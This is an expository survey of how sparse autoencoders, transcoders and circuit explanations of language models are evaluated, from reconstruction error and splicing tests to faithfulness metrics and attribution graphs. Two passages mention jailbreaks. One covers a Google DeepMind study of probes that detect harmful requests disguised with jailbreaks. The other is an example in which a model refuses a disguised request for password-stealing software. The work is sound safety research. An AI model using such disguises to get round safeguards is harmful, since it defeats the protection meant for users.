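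Their other attempt used SAE reconstructions from earlier in the model. Reconstructions of the layer-19 residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6–10% of the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction. The earlier components may help researchers who trace circuits, where this error appears as unexplained "error nodes", but most of the error remains.

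### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, and it also appeared when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because they suggested that SAEs systematically miss something the model relies on.

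The comparison depends on how the random errors are chosen. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Activations therefore usually vary little along a random direction, and the model may be less sensitive to it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two more realistic baselines. One moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, and the other used artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. An earlier study had moved the activation toward another one, but they avoided this because it also removes part of the original and has an unusually large effect.

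Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's measurement, but the KL divergence of their new baselines was generally much closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe the gap as having disappeared, because Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers that they could not explain.

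SAE errors thus seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, which removes most of the evidence that they are unusually harmful. They still disrupt the model much more than evenly spread noise does. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also finds that SAE reconstructions mostly behave like real activations. Its experiment gradually moved one activation toward another and recorded the step at which the model's output changed most sharply. This happened around step 41 when the target was either a real activation or its reconstruction, and around step 52 when the target was random. A small, systematic difference between real activations and reconstructions remained.

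### Dense and curved structure

Later work further supports the idea that activations contain a dense part. Many SAEs have some latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which could be an artifact of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the directions of these latents from the activations and training a new SAE. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations. However, they are part of the SAE's reconstruction, so the experiment does not show how much of the residual is dense.

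Another possibility is that some features are curved. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle. An SAE can approximate a circle by placing many latents around it, each active on a short arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worried that SAEs would use most of their latents on a few common curved features and never learn the rarer ones.

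In one model of how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scale, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a feature is proportional to n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly, in proportion to the size raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would learn only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

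Those values are within the range that Michaud and colleagues considered. The frequencies of real SAE latents suggest an α of 0.5–0.7, and SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05. But the points on a hollow sphere all have the same strength, and when the researchers let the strength vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Such crowding should also produce groups of nearly identical directions, but they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They leave the question open, though their evidence is mostly against crowding.

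Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature affects the error floor. A few active latents span a flat space, so they fit a curved surface only approximately, and the error grows with the curvature. The researchers created 150 artificial datasets, each a surface with a known dimension and curvature, and trained SAEs with up to 4,096 latents. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the number of latents grew, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the largest SAE's error, and dimension explained 23%.

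The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but this was an easy test because each SAE had 32 active latents per token and the surfaces had at most 16 dimensions. In the Gemma models, layers with higher curvature and dimension also had higher estimated error floors, but this comparison covers only three layers per model. Curvature alone does not prove that a permanent floor exists, because a larger dictionary can cover a curved surface with smaller flat pieces. Curvature may instead make the error fall so slowly that the difference from a permanent floor does not matter in practice.

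### Dictionaries for a single subject

Training can also leave a feature in the residual because including it would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would gain in reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that even an optimal dictionary omits such a feature. The balance depends on the text. In the paper's tests, SAEs trained on web text left out features that, on code, would have improved reconstruction by more than they added to the penalty. A dictionary trained on code would presumably include some of those features.

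O'Neill and colleagues followed this reasoning when they trained medical SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions, or 50 million tokens. They repeated the analysis of linear and nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The general-purpose SAEs again left a residual that was partly predictable from the activation, so this finding from 2024 holds on a different kind of text. The medical SAEs left a smaller, less predictable residual, as we would expect if much of the linear error consists of unlearned features.

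O'Neill and colleagues report that the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU than the general-purpose ones, even though their total error was lower. They conclude that a specialized SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires, but a less predictable residual is weak evidence for this. Engels and colleagues saw the same change between smaller and larger general-purpose SAEs, and the larger ones still had linear error.

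## From reconstructed activations to preserved behavior

An SAE can explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still damage the model's predictions. Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, but the model's later layers may depend on other directions instead.

Suppose an activation has two independent entries. The first, u, is +10 or −10, and the second, v, is +1 or −1, with both values equally likely in each case. The later layers ignore u and use v to choose between two possible next tokens. They give the correct token a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten, on average, and 10% in the rest. If v is set to 0, they give each token 50%.

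| Activation passed to the later layers | Explained share | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 0.33 |
| u exact, v set to 0 | 99% | 0.69 |
| v exact, u set to 0 | 1% | 0.33 |
| Both set to 0 | 0% | 0.69 |

A reconstruction can explain 99% of the variance in a model's activations and still be as bad for the model as no information at all, while one that explains 1% can work perfectly. This is possible because the effect of an error on the loss doesn't depend on how much variance the reconstruction explains. For small errors, the change in loss is roughly the sum, over all directions, of the error in each direction times the loss's sensitivity to that direction.

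Real SAEs show milder versions of the same mismatch. The 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* tests SAEs with eight active latents in the middle layers of two small language models. The SAE explained 81% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 96% in the larger Pythia-410M, yet replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 66% and 76%, respectively. The squared error was 3.7 times as large in the bigger model, but the variance was 18 times as large, so the explained share went up. The difference between the two loss increases is uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap and the larger SAE probably needed more training. A comparison within Pythia-70M is clearer. Training the SAE on five times as much data raised the explained share only from 81% to 86% but halved the increase in loss, from 66% to 33%.

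Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten models, because some tokens have very large activations. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. When they removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction, the damage to the affected models' predictions fell by up to 44% with the same number of active latents. Total variance explained can barely reflect such an improvement when it is already at 99.96%.

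A approximation with worse reconstruction can also preserve behavior better. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few latents at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and corrected their combined output with a trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, this version had a much higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model. Part of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence.

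### The splicing test

Researchers measure the effect on predictions by splicing the reconstruction into the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes a typical procedure, which uses 1,000 passages that the SAE did not see in training:

1. Run the intact model and record its cross-entropy loss.
2. Run it again, but replace the activation at one layer with the ablation baseline, here a vector of zeros. The later layers compute as usual. Record the loss.
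3. Run it a third time with the SAE's reconstruction in the same place, and record the loss.

The score compares the three losses:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) ÷ (ablated loss − intact loss)

A score of 100% means the spliced model has the same loss as the intact one, and 0% means the reconstruction is no better than the ablation baseline.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the score. Suppose the intact loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.2. If the ablated model has a loss of 10, loss recovered is 6.8 ÷ 7 = 97%. If the ablated model has a loss of 5, the same SAE scores 1.8 ÷ 2 = 90%. Gao and colleagues point out that setting the residual stream to zero causes a very high loss, so even a poor reconstruction can get a high score.

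*SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean activation as its baseline instead of zero, which is usually less destructive because it preserves whatever is common to all tokens. The research log on the Pythia models has no ablated run and divides the increase in loss by the intact loss, which would give 93% in the example above. Papers that report only a percentage are therefore hard to compare. If they reported all three losses, readers could calculate any of these scores.

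Loss recovered can also exceed 100%. *Prisma* (2025) reports that SAE reconstructions lowered the loss in some layers of the vision models CLIP and DINO, possibly by removing noise. *ScopeSAE* (2026) finds a similar effect and attributes it to the SAE leaving out parts of the activation that do not affect the prediction locally. A lower loss means that the spliced model is better at its task but no longer behaves like the original, so a reconstruction that lowers the loss is not a better explanation of the original than one that leaves the loss unchanged.

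### Measuring the damage in training compute

Gao and colleagues propose a measure that needs no ablation baseline. It is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one, as a percentage of the compute used to train the original model. To calculate it, researchers need the losses of similar models trained with less compute. In the example above, if a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute has a loss of 3.2, the score is 10%, although loss recovered is 97% or 90%.

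This is why the same GPT-4 SAE could score 98.2% on one measure and 10% on the other. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* cites the 10% figure in its list of the method's limitations.

Few later papers report the measure. One that does is Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small, four-layer language model into about 10,000 simple pieces that matter for at least some inputs, and trained a second network to estimate which pieces each token needs. On average, a token needed 205. They compared the loss of the reduced model with the original's loss at earlier points in its own training:

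| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. An increase of 0.01 in loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, and an increase of 0.13 is equivalent to losing 73%. Measuring damage in compute therefore makes it easier to see damage that is hard to detect from loss recovered, but the result is also sensitive to small errors in measuring the loss.

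Bushnaq and colleagues note that their 8–27% for a whole model compares well with 10% for one layer of GPT-4. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The two figures may also use different reference points, because a model stopped partway through training differs from one trained to completion on a smaller budget.

### KL divergence, top-1 agreement and task accuracy

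Loss recovered and the compute measure depend on average loss, so they can miss changes in individual predictions that KL divergence detects. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models assign the highest probability to the same token. It is easier to interpret, but it ignores everything except which token ranks first.

KL divergence can be small even when top-1 agreement fails, and large even when it holds. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the spliced model gives them 49% and 51%, the top choice changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities change from 99% and 1% to 60% and 40%, the top choice stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.46.

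*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse dictionary to reconstruct the unembedding matrix, which scores the possible next tokens. For Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstruction captured most of the variance in the matrix but preserved the model's top token in only 33% of cases. How often the top token stayed the same also varied between models whose matrices were reconstructed about equally well. In the Qwen3.5 models, the top token was more likely to stay the same if it had a large lead over the runner-up, so some of the changes occurred where the top two tokens had close scores.

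Task accuracy measures how often a model answers test questions correctly. It shows whether a skill survives, but not whether the spliced model uses it in the same cases. Suppose the original and spliced models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Their accuracy is the same, but they may have only 40 correct answers in common, because the spliced model could get 30 of the original's correct answers wrong and 30 other questions right.

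A method can score worse on one of these measures and still do better at something else. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, transcoders scored worse than neurons on KL divergence but were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent for a phrase responded to that phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Each phrase is rare, so representing it may do little to improve the average prediction, but someone searching the model for that phrase would want the transcoder.

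### Replacing many layers at once

The usual splicing test replaces one activation and leaves the rest of the model intact. Explaining the whole model requires replacing many components, and errors can build up. The second approximation receives inputs that the first has already distorted, and these may differ from anything in its training data. Even without this effect, if each of 26 replacements independently preserved the top token 98% of the time, all 26 would preserve it only 59% of the time.

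Bushnaq and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in their four-layer model, using transcoders trained separately for each MLP. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56–0.99. Four times the single-MLP increase would be 0.52–0.76, so the combined increase was roughly the sum of the individual increases in the best case and somewhat larger than the sum in the other cases.

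Training the transcoders together can reduce the total. The researchers trained two kinds to match the original model's output. In the first, each transcoder received the inputs that the intact model would have produced. In the second, it received inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders. Under the conditions they were trained for, the best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 for the first kind and 0.32 for the second. When the researchers swapped the conditions, the increases were 2.9–3.5 and 1.6–2.2, respectively.

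A transcoder that accurately copied its own MLP would do about equally well under both conditions. These transcoders had instead learned either to compensate for each other's errors or to depend on there being none. A low loss with every layer replaced is weak evidence that each transcoder copies its MLP accurately, especially if the transcoders were trained to minimize that same loss. The researchers' own method, which keeps a subset of the original weights, raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 under every condition. It did worse than the best transcoders did in their best condition, but its results varied far less between conditions.

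Results on larger models suggest that replacement models still miss much of the original's behavior. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), they matched the original's output in only around 50% of cases, even for relatively simple behaviors. Some researchers keep errors from accumulating by adding the exact error back at every layer. Shi and colleagues explain that such a model reproduces the original perfectly on a given prompt only because these added terms, called "error nodes", absorb everything the transcoders miss. The perfect match is therefore not evidence of how good the transcoders are.

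### SAEBench and concept tests

Preserving behavior is different from finding useful concepts. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of several kinds on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They measured loss recovered, how well the latents matched known concepts, how well a language model could describe the latents, and whether separate concepts had separate latents.

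The clearest disagreement between recovered loss and tests of concepts involved Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. A small group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 of about 40–200, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but scored best on five tests of concepts, including finding a concept with a single latent and changing one fact about a city without changing others.

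One of the five tests measures absorption, which helps explain the disagreement. Suppose an SAE has latents for "mammal" and "pig". A text about pigs should activate both, but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by building the mammal direction into "pig" and keeping "mammal" off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so training for good reconstruction with few active latents rewards this shortcut. However, anyone who uses the "mammal" latent to find mammals will miss pigs. The nested dictionaries discourage absorption because the small group has to represent mammals without a "pig" latent that belongs to a larger group.

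The measures disagreed more when dictionaries were larger. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the share of loss recovered and the quality of the descriptions generally improved for every kind of SAE. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most kinds also got worse at removing an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier meant to identify professions, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

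More training data can have a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the data for one kind of SAE from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised loss recovered from 97.2% to 97.7% but lowered the score for avoiding absorption from 0.89 to 0.81. These SAEs had an L0 of nearly 2,000, far above the usual range, so the result may not apply to sparser ones.

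SAEBench does not show that Matryoshka SAEs are better in general. Their advantage at removing associations did not appear on Pythia-160M, and it often disappeared at an L0 above 200. The concept tests cover only concepts that have labeled data, which are a small part of what a language model represents. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the score would hide tradeoffs between the measures.

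### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

A practical task can show whether a reconstruction keeps the information that the task requires. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the classifiers on new prompts from the same sources and on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks. They expected classifiers that used only a few SAE latents to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because such classifiers would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

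The opposite happened. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, was almost perfect on both tests and scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on familiar prompts, but they were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

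This failure has two possible sources: the SAE may lose the relevant information, or it may keep the information but spread it over many latents. To separate them, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the full reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.002 | 0.048 |
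| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstructions contained nearly everything the probe needed. On unfamiliar prompts, the probability of ranking a pair wrongly rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. Perhaps familiar prompts contain so many clues to harmful intent that losing some does not matter, but the SAE discards some of the clues that still work when the phrasing changes. A test on familiar data can therefore miss an important loss of information. Fine-tuning on chats recovered only about a fifth of the loss, so unsuitable training data cannot fully explain it.

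The experiment covers one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly. The SAE latents did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a flaw that the linear probe would presumably have relied on. They corrected it before running the comparison, and the correction helped the linear probe too.

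This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs at finding accidental patterns and flaws in datasets.

A probe is trained anew on the reconstructions, whereas splicing passes them to the model's later layers, which are not retrained. The probe may therefore extract information that the later layers cannot use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs to preserve the information that linear probes can extract, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. It cautions that preserving this information does not guarantee that the original model can use the reconstruction.

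## How much of an output a circuit accounts for

The splicing test measures how well a reconstruction can replace an activation on all kinds of text. Researchers who propose a circuit claim only that a small set of the model's parts is enough to produce one behavior. The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2023. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit consists of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that together select the right name.

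### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, researchers keep its components and ablate the others:

1. They run the intact model on a set of prompts and record a metric. For IOI this is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong name before the model converts its scores into probabilities.
2. They run the model again, but replace every component outside the circuit with an ablated value, such as its mean over many prompts.
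3. They ablate everything, including the circuit, to get the ablation baseline.

faithfulness = (circuit's metric − ablated metric) ÷ (intact metric − ablated metric)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and averages each difference over the prompts. The formula has the same form as loss recovered. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's and got 87%.

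Faithfulness can exceed 100% because some parts of a model lower the score of the right answer. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4, to which the circuit contributes +6 and the other components −2. If the difference is 0 when every component is ablated, then ablating only the components outside the circuit leaves 6, and faithfulness is 6/4, or 150%. Components that lower the right answer's score seem to be common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often contain latents that become active just before a particular token and reduce that token's score, perhaps to regulate the model's confidence. A circuit that leaves out such components does the task better than the full model, but a circuit with 150% faithfulness matches the model no more closely than one with 50%.

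The logit difference also depends on only two tokens, so a circuit can match it exactly and still rank a third word above both names. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the top of its output distribution, which is a weaker result than reproducing the whole distribution.

A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose two heads can each produce the right name alone. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 100%, but ablating that head in the full model changes nothing, because the other one still works. Arora and colleagues therefore also calculate completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A good circuit has a completeness of 0, but the one-head circuit has 100%. Wang and colleagues' original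 test is stricter. It removes the same components from the circuit and the full model, and requires the results to match for every possible subset of the circuit.

The way researchers search for a circuit affects which of these parts they find. If they start with the intact model and ablate one component at a time, neither of the two heads seems necessary. If they start with an ablated model and restore one component at a time, either head brings the answer back, so they find both. But restoring one component at a time misses pairs that work only together, while ablation finds them because removing either member breaks the pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of search for this reason.

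### Averages over prompts

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and a circuit has a difference of 6 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 100%, even though it is wrong by 2 on every prompt and predicts the model less accurately than a constant guess of 4 would.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that high can occur when the model hardly prefers either name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, faithfulness is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but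 not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The order of the calculation also matters, as it did for the fraction of variance unexplained. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

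### How the ablation changes the score

To get 87%, Wang and colleagues replaced whole components with their mean activations, and did so separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
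| Ignore token positions when deciding what to ablate | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name. Ablating a whole component changes the input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections at particular positions is arguably the fairest test. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

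The replacement value determines what information an ablation removes. Setting a component to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing it with its mean, or with its activation on a similar prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues show the difference on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection in the transformer carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three search methods that replace activations with those from other inputs appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues stopped counting it as part of the true circuit, all three methods found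 the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit is meant to explain. For indirect object identification (IOI), Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination of methods, so the reported percentages were not comparable.

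Later benchmarks have dealt with this mainly by having everyone use the same procedure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, averages scores over circuits of many sizes. It also scores separately how well a circuit does the task and how far its behavior is from the model's. On the distance score, a faithfulness of 120% is as bad as one of 80%. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* instead turns criteria similar to Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests. A shared procedure makes scores comparable, but researchers still have to decide which ablation suits their question.

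### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which components matter, but not whether researchers are right about what each component does. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks both. Researchers first write down a hypothesis about what information each component carries. They then replace each component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt that should give it the same information. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behavior should persist.

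For example, suppose the hypothesis is that one head carries only the name that occurs twice. In the sentence about John and Mary, researchers could replace the head's activation with one from a sentence in which John also occurs twice but the other name and the place differ. If the model stops answering "Mary", the head must also carry something else that the model needs. An ordinary faithfulness test would not reveal this, because it leaves the head's activation intact.

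The full test makes separate replacements for every path from the input to the output. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits above describe a task across many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead traces how a model produced one token on one prompt. It replaces all the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting model is called a replacement model.

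For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million latents, 235 active and an error of 21.7%. The 18-layer replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts on which the original's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%.

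A model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to how the original produced a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the factors it uses to rescale activations.
2. They add an error node to each MLP's reconstruction at each token, equal to the original output minus the reconstruction.
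3. They hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.

The corrected model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. An attribution graph shows how it computes that output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Because of step 3, each latent's total input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each edge is one of these contributions.

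### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes guarantee that every graph matches the model's output, so Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, because only these have no inputs.

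replacement score = strength of paths that start at tokens ÷ strength of all paths

completeness score = share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8 = 0.78. The completeness score counts each step that the graph explains, while the replacement score counts only unbroken paths back to the prompt. The best value for both scores is 1, unlike the completeness of an ordinary circuit, where 0 is best.

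On an example prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ more because paths are longer with separate transcoders. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the second, paths of those lengths keep about 60% and 40%, which is close to the replacement scores.

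Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" latents strengthening one another, and also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the "Copenhagen" chain to latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work in several steps, the cross-layer version misdescribes it, despite its higher score.

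The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For an acronym prompt, they kept nodes up to four different shares of the total influence:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are even simpler. Researchers choose the most interesting nodes by hand and group them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the result because it omits obvious but necessary parts, such as latents that recognize a math problem, so the scores above do not apply to the diagrams most readers see.

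Newer transcoders have improved on these results only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a transcoder for Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active latents across 36 layers as needed, instead of using ten in each. This lowered the average FVU from 27.6% to 27.1% and raised both graph scores. With ten latents per layer, the FVU was above 40% in layers 15–19, and flexible allocation lowered it there by only 1.3–1.6 points. Lindsey and colleagues typically found the most abstract latents in the middle of their graphs. If the same is true of Qwen, error nodes may be largest in the layers with the most abstract latents, where an explanation would be most useful.

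### What error nodes hide

Error nodes show where in a graph the transcoder failed and how much that failure influenced the output. They have no inputs or interpretation, however, so if an influence passes through one, the graph shows its size but not its source.

Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with misspellings and random capital letters, and the model refused. The graph showed active latents related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to recognize the request as harmful. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is also where someone checking a model for safety might most need an explanation.

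Error nodes are also fixed numbers, so the corrected model is guaranteed to match the original only on the prompt researchers built it for, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Suppose an MLP computes 3x and the transcoder computes 2x. When x is 1, the error node is 1, which gives the correct total of 3. If a researcher then raises x to 2, the MLP gives 6, but the corrected model gives 4 + 1 = 5.

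Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by changing the same activation in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they removed latents one at a time and found that the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The graphs therefore show fairly well which latents matter, but are much less accurate about the size of effects many layers later.

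Neither score measures what the graphs leave out about attention. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph attributed this choice to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified B as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies from the original model. A graph could therefore have a replacement score of 1 and still omit the most important step.

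Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter estimate is subjective, but it includes failures that the scores don't reflect, so it probably better indicates how often the method helps.

### Circuits made of neurons

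A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no error nodes, because none of its components are approximations. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons, partly because such circuits seemed to need too many of them. An MLP calculates its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Arora and colleagues found that the circuits had seemed so large mainly because earlier comparisons used the entries of this output instead of the activations. Circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller.

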